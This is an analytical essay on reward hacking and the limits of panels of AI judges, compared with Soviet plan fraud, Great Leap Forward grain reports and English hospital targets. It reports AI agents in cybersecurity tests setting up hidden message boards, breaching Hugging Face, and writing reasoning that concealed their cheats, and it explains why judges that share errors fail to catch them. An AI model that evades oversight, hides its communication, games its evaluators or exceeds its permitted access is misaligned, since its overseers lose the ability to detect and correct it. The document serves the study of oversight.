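METR's investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI systems to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so some details may be wrong. They didn't investigate how training produced the behavior, and the account of training above is OpenAI's own. OpenAI says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems in the same test.

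### Whether uniform cheating is easier to notice

An exploit shared by many agents may be hard to miss, since examining any one of them could reveal it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports this. By the end of training, a model's answers were often so full of a shortcut that an auditor could tell something had gone wrong. However, most of the shortcuts were recognizable words or templates, and the study cautions that subtler ones may be harder to find.

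A reviewer also has to recognize a cheat. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) has a detector read a group of runs together and flag the outliers, which may not work if every run contains the same cheat. Reading the agents' written reasoning may not help either. In two of the models that Hu and colleagues trained, the reasoning concealed or disguised about 30% of the cheats, and in two others it did so for nearly all of them.

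People at OpenAI did notice the agents' activity. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents using the software store to communicate during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found there, but its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

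OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI didn't detect the renewed activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.

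## Whether adding more AI judges restores independence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face all faced one scorer, and the obvious remedy is to use several. If five judges grade each report and the ruler averages their scores, an inspector gains much less by fooling one judge. But averaging protects the ruler only against flaws the judges don't share.

### Five reward models in place of one

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the remedy at Google with reward models, some of which had more in common than others. They trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each model was trained on. They then made five reward models from each base model, again with different seeds.

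All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models built on different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. The human preferences in the training data had determined how the models scored ordinary answers, but their scores for unusual answers were largely due to chance.

This kind of disagreement makes a panel useful. The reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model evaluated their choices. The larger model preferred the chosen summary to an unoptimized one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it. Averaging the scores of five reward models with the same base model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different base models raised it to 90%. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the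 training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with panels that had different base models.

Even in those panels, the reward models shared biases. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers people preferred and about 8% of those they rejected, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor lists. Yet after a language model was trained for helpfulness against the average of five reward models, about half of its answers contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case the individual reward models shared the bias, so averaging didn't remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that reward models extrapolate in similar ways when answers are very unlike their training data.

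*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a harsher test on school mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions, and its reward rose with the probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the real answers. As training continued far past this point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with repeated answers and empty assurances that they had to be right.

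A repeat of the experiment averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from four developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The model had found templates that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

### What a panel of judges is worth

The evaluators in that experiment were small, and stronger judges might be harder to fool all at once. Several studies have measured how strongly the errors of such judges correlate by comparing each judge's answers with an answer key. They then use Kish's formula to convert the correlation into an effective number of judges.

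The panels differ a good deal. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on pairs of sentences, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the answer key. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses. Their main panel was five small open models, each with two prompts. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 judges that label products for online shops, including several that share a model family. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one small model bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was true.

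| Panel | Measured by | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one small model | Begin and colleagues | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 3 frontier models from 3 companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 models from 7 companies | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges for product labels | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
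| 6 frontier and 5 small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Enlarging a panel of AI judges soon adds little independence. In Kohli's data, five judges were worth almost 2.0 independent ones, and the other four added about 0.2. When Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies from 5 to 40, the effective number of independent judges stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the questions in the main dataset. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, with 9.1% wrong compared with 37% of majority verdicts when at least one judge dissented.

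The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on this dataset and beat it by 6.5 points on another. This comparison makes panels look worse than they are, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. Kohli's panel scored about 4.5 points higher than its average member, and the panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members. Using a panel is therefore often sensible, as long as the user doesn't treat nine judges as nine independent opinions.

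### Why different companies don't help more

Using judges from different companies did not ensure independent errors in Kohli's data. The three pairs with the most similar errors each paired judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.9.

Accuracy seems to be part of the reason models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But accurate models also made more similar errors than weak ones did, even when both company and architecture differed. On the larger of their two leaderboards, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

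In a more recent example, Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges, each of which was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected under independence.

Some of this correlation could come from questions that are hard for everyone, as Jo and colleagues warned. Hossain and colleagues checked this by adjusting for each comparison's difficulty for small open models. The correlation among frontier judges hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The check isn't conclusive, because small models may have difficulty with different comparisons than frontier judges do.

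The errors of frontier models and small open models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to six frontier models therefore doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier judges alone. The effective number measures how much the errors overlap, so a weak judge can raise it by making many errors that the other judges don't make.

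The same trade-off appears when developers add randomness. When Begin and colleagues made their copies choose words more randomly, the effective number rose from 1.2 to 3.4 at the highest setting, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Giving each copy a different role, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked better, raising the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1 without measurably reducing accuracy. Asking judges to reason in writing slightly lowered the effective number in Kohli's data, from 2.2 to 1.9.

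The training that makes models helpful may also make their errors more alike. Begin and colleagues compared a model before and after direct preference optimization. The correlation among copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the one with 70 billion. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three different open models with a related method, the correlation among the resulting judges fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results could be right, since training might make copies of one model more alike without doing the same to different companies' models. Begin and colleagues also say their correlations may be inflated because their questions target popular misconceptions.

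Models may also have learned the same mistakes from human writing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for 568 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. The figure is high partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By this definition, two perfect forecasters who both gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors.

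Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT existed varied from topic to topic in much the same way as the models' biases. The comparison covers only five topics, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If it isn't, adding humans to a panel of AI judges may restore less independence than one would hope.

Kohli found that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But the calculation treats people as interchangeable, drawing ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each question instead of following the same ten people throughout. The majority of that pool also defined the right answer, so if most people misread a sentence, their reading counted as correct and a model that read it properly counted as wrong. The comparison therefore can't detect errors that most humans share, and it favors the human panel.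 We can also infer little from it about officials who answer to the same ruler and may adjust their opinions to suit him.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a test in which three leading models graded a pitch deck for a company that planned to tutor Chinese schoolchildren for profit. The models praised the deck's formatting and confident projections, but all three overlooked that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the deck 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3. Anyone who saw only the scores would have taken the agreement as a sign that the pitch was sound.

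To see why the scores couldn't have warned anyone, write $q$ for a report's true quality and, as before, split each judge's error into a shared part $s$ and a separate part $u_j$. Judge $j$ then gives the report the score

$$r_j=q+s+u_j.$$

The average of $J$ scores is $q+s+\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the separate errors, so it still contains the whole shared error. But the difference between one judge's score and the average is $u_j-\bar u$, and the shared error has disappeared from it. If the separate errors are independent of each other and average zero, then

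$$\text{expected squared disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Suppose nine judges share an error that is typically 10 points, and each also makes a separate error that is typically 3 points. Their scores will usually lie within a few points of each other, but their average will typically be off by about 10. Now suppose nine other judges have no shared error, but each makes a separate error that is typically 10 points. Their widely scattered scores will make them look less reliable, but their average will typically be off by only 3.3 points, a third of the first panel's error.

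Perhaps a cleverer calculation could recover the shared error from the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless it uses information from outside or makes extra assumptions. Write $e_j=s+u_j$ for a judge's whole error, and let $h$ be any number, which may differ from report to report. Imagine a second world in which each report is better by $h$ and every judge's error is lower by $h$. The scores in that world are

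$$(q+h)+(e_j-h)=q+e_j=r_j.$$

Every judge gives every report exactly the same score in both worlds, so any calculation that uses only the scores will give the same result in both, even though the quality of the reports differs. If nine judges all score a factory at about 80, it may deserve 80, or it may deserve 30 and every judge is 50 points too generous. This is true for any number of judges, so the ruler can't find out which world he is in by hiring more.

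The extra assumptions can be convenient but risky. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a test for AI models that has no factual answer key and instead gives more weight to judges with whom the other judges agree. The test assumes that competent judges have only the truth in common, and the paper acknowledges that a shared misunderstanding would pass for truth. Kohli tried an established method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone. On the main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

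Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank a language model's answers as training went on, especially when the reward models had different base models. A developer who sees this can stop and investigate. If the judges keep agreeing, though, the answers may be good, or the language model may have learned to produce something that all the judges overrate.

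### What an outside anchor has to be

An anchor is information about true quality that comes from outside the panel. Every correlation in the table above depends on one, because researchers need an answer key to identify errors. Rentschler and Roberts also used an anchor to prevent the collapse in their experiment. When they showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly, so a few known answers helped more than three additional evaluators.

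Developers often use one stronger AI judge as the anchor. If its score is $q+\eta$, where $\eta$ is its own error, then judge $j$'s error $e_j$ appears to be $e_j-\eta$. Every judge's apparent error includes the same $-\eta$, so the anchor's error looks like one the judges share. If the panel's true shared error is typically 6 points and the anchor has an unrelated error of typically 8, the shared error will appear to be $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$ points.

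The opposite result, in which the shared error appears to be zero, is more dangerous. It occurs when the stronger judge has the same shared error as the panel, so that $\eta=s$ and the subtraction leaves only $u_j$. Something like this may have happened in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose large referee was trained on the same human preferences as the panel. They found more reward hacking when they used a different model, PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on those preferences.

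Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can solve the first problem. Let the anchors have errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ that are independent of each other and of the panel, and write $\bar e$ for the error of the panel's average score. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\bar e),$$

so the anchors' own errors drop out. The independence is essential, and Afrin and Shihab think it more credible if the anchors work in different ways. An exact checking program and a separate AI judge would be a better choice than two closely related language models.

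*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines cases where a cheaper type of judge, called a decision model, confidently contradicted the answer key. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three language models matched the decision model's. These quite different judges may share the same blind spots, but the key may also be wrong in some of these cases, and counting votes can't show which ones.

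### Similar models and a common standard

AI judges can share an error because the models resemble each other or because they all apply the same principal's standard. Using different models can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

Suppose the ruler's standard contributes an error with variance $P$, each family of models adds its own error with variance $M$, and each judge adds a separate error with variance $U$. If he divides $J$ judges equally among $F$ unrelated families, the variance of the average error is

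$$P+\frac{M}{F}+\frac{U}{J}.$$

Suppose the error shared by all judges is typically 4 points, the error shared within a family is 8, and each judge's own error is 6. The average of nine judges from one family will typically be off by 9.2 points. Using nine judges from nine families reduces this to 5.2, a large improvement, but adding more judges or families can't reduce it below the 4 points that all judges share. The measurements also show that real families are related, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

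The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training are an example of an error in the standard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts, even though a strong judge had supervised the training. Better or more varied judges wouldn't have helped if they had all used that rubric.

It isn't always clear why judges make the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the mistakes of a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The researchers take this as a sign that applying rubrics is difficult in itself. However, both judges were OpenAI models, which could also explain the similarity.

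Experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that a common standard also produces much of the agreement among AI judges. When three leading models each wrote their own rubric, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.24. Giving the models the same five headings, such as content and style, was enough to restore 62% of the total agreement, even though each model still wrote its own criteria under them. High agreement among judges may therefore be an effect of the headings they share.

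Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since the judges may have become noisier. Song and colleagues argue against that explanation by citing a version of the test in which the judges first had to recall relevant knowledge. Agreement rose for educational and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell for literature. For the pitch deck, Claude recalled the Chinese ban and lowered its score to 6.5, while GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini still gave 9.9 and praised the deck for turning policy constraints into an advantage.

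Even if the ruler hires judges from nine companies, all nine have a reason to approve locked exits if his ten-sentence standard describes them as harmless. If he let each judge write its own standard, some would probably object to the exits, but he would then have to decide whether to listen to judges who were no longer applying his standard.

The measured correlations may understate the ruler's difficulty. Kohli's judges, for example, answered a neutral question, and their instructions and the answer key came from different sources. If the ruler writes both, a judge that approves a factory with locked exits will match the key, and his test will record no error for that judge or any of the others.

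## Target gaming in the Soviet Union and other centrally run systems

States steered thousands of people by a single standard long before anyone trained a reward model. In the Soviet Union, tens of thousands of factories and farms worked toward numerical targets from one center. Their managers faced the same kind of target and distorted production in similar ways, even though they weren't copies of one another. They also falsified their results, usually with help from others and sometimes from their own superiors.

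### What a plan target counted

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set overall priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, a study of accounting fraud by Soviet managers, explains that most managers' rewards and reputations depended on the ratio of their output to the plan. A factory director who fell one percentage point short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. These figures come from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers in the 1950s. Because the bonus depended on reaching 100%, the last ton before the target was worth far more to a director than the first ton after it.

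Planners who oversee thousands of products need a unit for adding them up. Farms and logging enterprises usually had quotas by weight or volume, while industry, construction and transport had quotas in rubles, at prices the planners fixed in advance. Some factories also had targets in tons or pieces. Each unit left out something customers cared about.

Soviet plans that measured output by weight rewarded factories for making heavy products. *An Economic History of the USSR* (Nove, 1969) reports that factories made steel sheet too thick because their plans were in tons. To get credit for the same tonnage, a factory had to roll twice as much area of 2-millimeter sheet as of 4-millimeter sheet. Trucks made useless journeys because transport plans counted ton-kilometers, the weight of the load times the distance. In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about chandeliers that were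 too heavy because their output was also measured by weight. According to *Planning Problems in the USSR* (Ellman, 1973), a factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they were lighter.

Managers who were judged by the number of pieces they produced had little reason to care about quality. Harrison describes a brickworks near Moscow, run with forced labor, whose commandant counted more than a third of a million ungraded bricks toward the 1953 plan.

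Targets set in rubles can reward quality, since a better product can have a higher price. But an expensive product can also be an easy way to meet the plan, and Khrushchev complained about oversized sofas as well as chandeliers. Factories could influence the prices, too. Harrison and Kim (2006), in *Plans, Prices, and Corruption*, explain that when a factory introduced or modified a product, planners based the new price on costs that the factory itself reported. Suppose a factory must make a million rubles' worth of pumps at 100 rubles each, or 10,000 pumps. If it adds a new valve and persuades the planners to raise the price to 125 rubles, it needs to make only 8,000.

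The effect on national statistics was large. Harrison and Kim compare official growth rates from 1951 to 1987 with estimates by the CIA, which tried to remove hidden price increases. For machinery, the official rate was 11.2% a year and the CIA's was 5.6%. Over 36 years, the first rate multiplies output by about 46 and the second by about 7. For fuels, the rates were almost the same, 5.6% and 5.5%, presumably because producers could not easily pass off coal as a new product. The CIA's figures are only estimates, but Harrison and Kim consider them the best available.

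Ruble targets also rewarded factories for unfinished goods, according to Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning*. Before emigrating, Kushnirsky had worked for almost 14 years at a research institute under Gosplan, the state planning committee. Until 1965 the main target was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its plan by starting many products and completing few. Managers understated their stocks of unfinished goods when the plan was being made and overstated them when reporting results. A 1965 reform switched the main target to sales revenue, which excluded unsold goods, but Kushnirsky writes that the reform as a whole failed to achieve its goals. He thought most planners were well qualified, and he blamed the system's economic principles more than the people who applied them.

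The most famous story about Soviet targets concerns a nail factory that makes tiny nails when its target is the number of nails and enormous ones when its target is their total weight. The giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, in which a single nail hangs from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and an official replies that the important thing is to have fulfilled the plan. *Newsweek* printed a tamer version in 1957 about a factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, that made only small nails under one target, only large ones under the next, and never any medium ones. It is unclear whether that factory existed, but there is better evidence of the same problem with steel sheet and chandeliers.

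### Why good managers held back

Planners also had to set next year's target, and the obvious guide was the factory's output this year. A manager who far exceeded the plan could therefore expect a harder one next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 tons a year with good supplies, or 110 tons if supplies arrive late, which happens in half of all years. This year supplies are good and the target is 100 tons. The manager earns 1,000 rubles for reaching the target and 20 rubles for each ton above it. Next year's target will equal this year's output, and the manager will retire at the end of next year.

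| | Makes 120 tons this year | Makes 105 tons this year |
|---|---|---|
| This year's bonus | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Next year's target | 120 tons | 105 tons |
| Next year's bonus with good supplies | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Next year's bonus with late supplies | 0 | 1,100 |
| Expected total over both years | 1,900 | 2,300 |

By holding back 15 tons, the manager gives up 300 rubles now and can expect 700 more next year. As Nove wrote in 1958, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Bevan and Hood quote him in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), a study of English health targets that draws on Soviet experience. Harrison found the same caution among managers who made up their figures. In 16 cases where he could see the false claim, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%.

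The ratchet doesn't always make managers hold back. A manager who expects to change jobs at the end of this year would make all 120 tons. So would one who earned more than 100 rubles for each extra ton, because the immediate reward would outweigh the risk of missing next year's target. Using a more general model, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) found in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* that managers hide their capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can even use the ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing.

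### Why false reports needed accomplices

Managers could also meet the plan by reporting goods that didn't exist. Russians called these fictional additions *pripiski*. For a long time, Western economists knew about them mainly from emigrants and the censored Soviet press. Harrison instead used two sets of records from the Soviet archives.

The first set dates from a crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and justice officials summarized 59 of them for Moscow, often in a few lines. The second set comes from the party's own investigators, who had to examine party members before a court could try them. Their files contain 101 cases of suspected plan fraud from 1943 to 1962, and they considered 88 of these proven.

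These exaggerations were large. Where the records allow a calculation, the fraud covered an average of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The average loss to the state in the party cases was nearly 1.7 million rubles, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 rubles. Emigrants had described small lies as common and large ones as dangerous and therefore rare.

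Both accounts may be right, because large frauds were more likely to reach Moscow's files. Harrison doesn't know how officials chose the party cases, and serious cases may also be overrepresented in the trial summaries. The average of 25% comes from only ten trials. Fewer than five party cases a year survive from a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, so the files are weak evidence of how common fraud was. Harrison infers that petty fraud was far more common than the records suggest. That fits what the emigrants remembered, but his estimate of the scale also relies on a comparison with surveys of misconduct among scientists, who worked in very different conditions from Soviet factory managers.

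The evidence is better on how managers got away with it. If a factory claimed to have delivered goods it never made, the buyer, who also had a plan to fulfill, would notice the shortage at once. The factory therefore needed the buyer to keep quiet, and often needed local officials to as well. Those officials had a reason to help, because they looked successful only if the factories and farms below them met their plans. Buyers and superiors made up 29% of the people accused in the party cases, which involved five people on average and 76 in one instance.

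Harrison describes a tank factory in Chelyabinsk that reported on August 31, 1943, that it had met its August plan. It finished the August tanks on September 15, so at the end of September it still had 44% of the September plan to complete. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to make up the difference by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported 100.3% for September, though it didn't reach that figure until the middle of October. Then the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory hadn't earned the prize, and their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

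Other schemes had no real output behind them. In November 1960, officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes, to be delivered in the spring. The state paid the farms 340 rubles a ton. If the farms failed to deliver, they would have to buy the potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. By spring the promised potatoes were gone, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles for potatoes they had never handed over. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, but they could show that they had met their plan, and the purchasing office could show 2,000 tons bought and sold. The potatoes never reached the people in the industrial east of Ukraine who were supposed to eat them.

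Each accomplice made a scheme safer because he could vouch for the others, and riskier because he could betray them. Harrison found fewer medium-sized groups in the records than he would expect from a smooth distribution, and suspects that these groups were the best at avoiding detection. This can't be checked directly because it is inferred from missing cases. The courts took conspiracy seriously. In the 1946–47 trials, each additional defendant was associated with about one more year in the longest prison sentence in a case, after allowing for the size of the fraud.

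Outside such crackdowns, the party was much more forgiving. In four out of five proven cases, it imposed nothing harsher than a transfer to another job. Experienced managers were hard to replace, and their superiors often couldn't tell whether they had lied to benefit themselves or to rescue an impossible plan. Harrison argues that when nobody dared tell the leadership that a plan was mistaken, fraud could be the second-best outcome for everyone involved.

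### How officials enlarged a leader's mistake

In the late 1950s, Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965. National meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases. Khrushchev believed him and praised him in public, and other regions made promises of their own.

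At first, Riazan and its imitators reported huge deliveries. They slaughtered large numbers of animals, including horses, and counted future deliveries as already made. They also bought meat elsewhere and delivered it to the state a second time. A single province could buy from its neighbors for a while, but the neighbors soon needed the same meat for their own plans. The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov killed himself, and the affair still counted against Khrushchev when the party removed him in 1964.

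Harrison thinks managers watched one another to learn how risky fraud was, and that each successful lie made the next one seem safer. No one had sent the provinces identical instructions to cheat. He compares the result to a financial bubble, with promises of meat in place of overpriced shares. His party cases peak sharply in 1960. He argues that the peak reflects more fraud and not just more investigation. The average fraud was also larger in years with more cases, whereas a crackdown would have brought in smaller offenses. The investigators later apologized for neglecting the warnings.

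Harrison also argues that consumers were better off in the long run because the provinces made up some of the meat they reported. To meet Khrushchev's target honestly, the provinces would have had to slaughter still more of the animals on which future meat production depended.

During China's Great Leap Forward, by contrast, false reports helped cause one of the worst famines in history. Mao Zedong believed that huge communes, deep plowing and dense planting would multiply the harvest. Local officials reported such gains, and each province had to compete with its neighbors' claims. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, nearly double the 195 million of the year before. In August 1959 it lowered the figure to 250 million. According to statistics China released after Mao's death, the 1958 harvest was actually 200 million tons, and harvests fell to 170 million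 in 1959 and about 144 million in 1960.

Unlike the invented meat, the invented grain led the state to take real food. If a village harvests 100 tons, reports 180, and owes the state 30% of its harvest, it must hand over 54 tons instead of 30. Something similar happened across China in 1959, when the state collected about 67 million tons of grain. This was a quarter of the 270 million tons it announced for the year, about the same share as in 1957, but about 40% of the actual harvest. Leaders who believed they had a surplus also let farmers plant about 9% less land with grain that year. Estimates of deaths in the famine mostly range from 15 to 45 million.

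The original error was Mao's belief, but the officials' reports seemed to confirm it, and his confidence then made honest reports more dangerous to send. Some provinces went much further than others. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked for an explanation in the careers of provincial party leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were alternates, who had no vote and could still hope for promotion. Full members had less to gain, because their next step was the Politburo, which very few would ever reach.

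Kung and Chen found that the rate of excess grain procurement (grain taken beyond the normal level) was about 3% higher in provinces under alternate members, which corresponded to about 1.1 additional deaths per 1,000 people. This is a correlation, and the two groups of leaders or their provinces may have differed in ways the study didn't capture. But Mao's orders alone can't easily explain the pattern, since he led all the provinces. Ambition seems to have led some officials to make his error worse than others did.

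### Shorter waits and moved ambulances

Targets can also achieve much of their purpose. From 2001 the British government gave each English hospital and ambulance organization a rating of up to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror", although its penalties were mild by Soviet standards.

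Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients stayed more than four hours. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but three years later even the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the waiting list had waited that long.

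Bevan and Hood treat the other three countries as a natural experiment, and the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole change to a general improvement in British health care. But it relies on figures that hospitals reported about themselves and that nobody systematically audited. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients were in and out within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said that this had happened to them. That was up from 69% in a similar survey two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures showed.

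Hospitals and ambulance services found many ways to improve their measured performance without improving care. An inspection found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times, and in some places a suspicious number of ambulances seemed to arrive in just under eight minutes. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, which helped them reach 75% of emergencies in time but made people in rural areas wait longer. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department, because the four-hour waiting limit applied only once they came in. Others put wheeled stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Doctors' surveys also found that hospitals called in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring their performance.

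The most serious harm occurred in care that the targets didn't count. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A separate study found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

Bevan and Hood cite studies in which 7% to 33% of organizations were caught gaming. They conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported progress was genuine, or how much worse unmeasured care became. They don't recommend abandoning targets, partly because the alternatives have well-known faults too. The patient surveys and the comparison with the rest of Britain suggest that many people did get treatment sooner, sometimes from hospitals that were manipulating their figures.

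### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

A Soviet planner and the ruler with 10,000 AI inspectors are in much the same position because neither can look at most of the work. Factories made thicker steel when their targets were set in tons, and language models wrote longer summaries when trained against reward models, for similar reasons. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which can apply even when the agents are honest.

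Impossible targets also seem to lead both people and AI agents to cheat. Economists have long suspected that Soviet managers lied more when plans were harder to meet, and the tank factory and the meat campaign fit this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often had tasks that no model had ever solved. In both settings, if a task can't be done and the evaluator can't accept that answer, cheating is the only way to succeed.

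Supervision failed in a similar way. According to Bevan and Hood, the bodies that oversaw Soviet factories had an interest in the same indicators as the factories, so they tolerated or encouraged gaming. The ruler's AI auditors may also pass bad reports, but because they share the inspectors' blind spots rather than because they have careers to protect.

The comparison is weakest on motives. Soviet managers wanted bonuses, feared disgrace and worried about next year's plan. An AI agent can learn to cheat without any of these motives. The ratchet effect, however, depends on an agent that expects a future target and adjusts for it. If training scores every report separately, an inspector gains nothing by doing worse today to get an easier target tomorrow. It might learn to hold back if its rewards depended on several rounds of work in which good results led to harder tasks.

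People also differ in how they respond to pressure. Bevan and Hood distinguish managers who report their own failures, those who try honestly but keep quiet about their failures, those who game targets when they get the chance, and a few who don't share the system's goals. In 2000 a London hospital reported its own bad results in heart and lung transplants and voluntarily suspended the program. Bevan and Hood fear that people who report their own failures gradually learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game the targets. Some people never do, but there may be no such exceptions among copies of one AI model.

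Soviet managers needed accomplices to cheat, which protected the state a little, and the ruler may not have even that protection. A director who reported tanks that didn't exist had to persuade the army's buyers to keep quiet, and his own workers could still expose him. In the last days of 1960, officials in Chelyabinsk certified 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plumbing and in some cases roofs, and furious residents made the fraud public. An AI inspector that approves a factory without checking its exits doesn't have to persuade anyone to keep quiet.

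Soviet leaders condemned *pripiski* (false additions to output reports) for decades and never got rid of them, but the ruler can retrain all his inspectors once he learns that they are inventing measurements.

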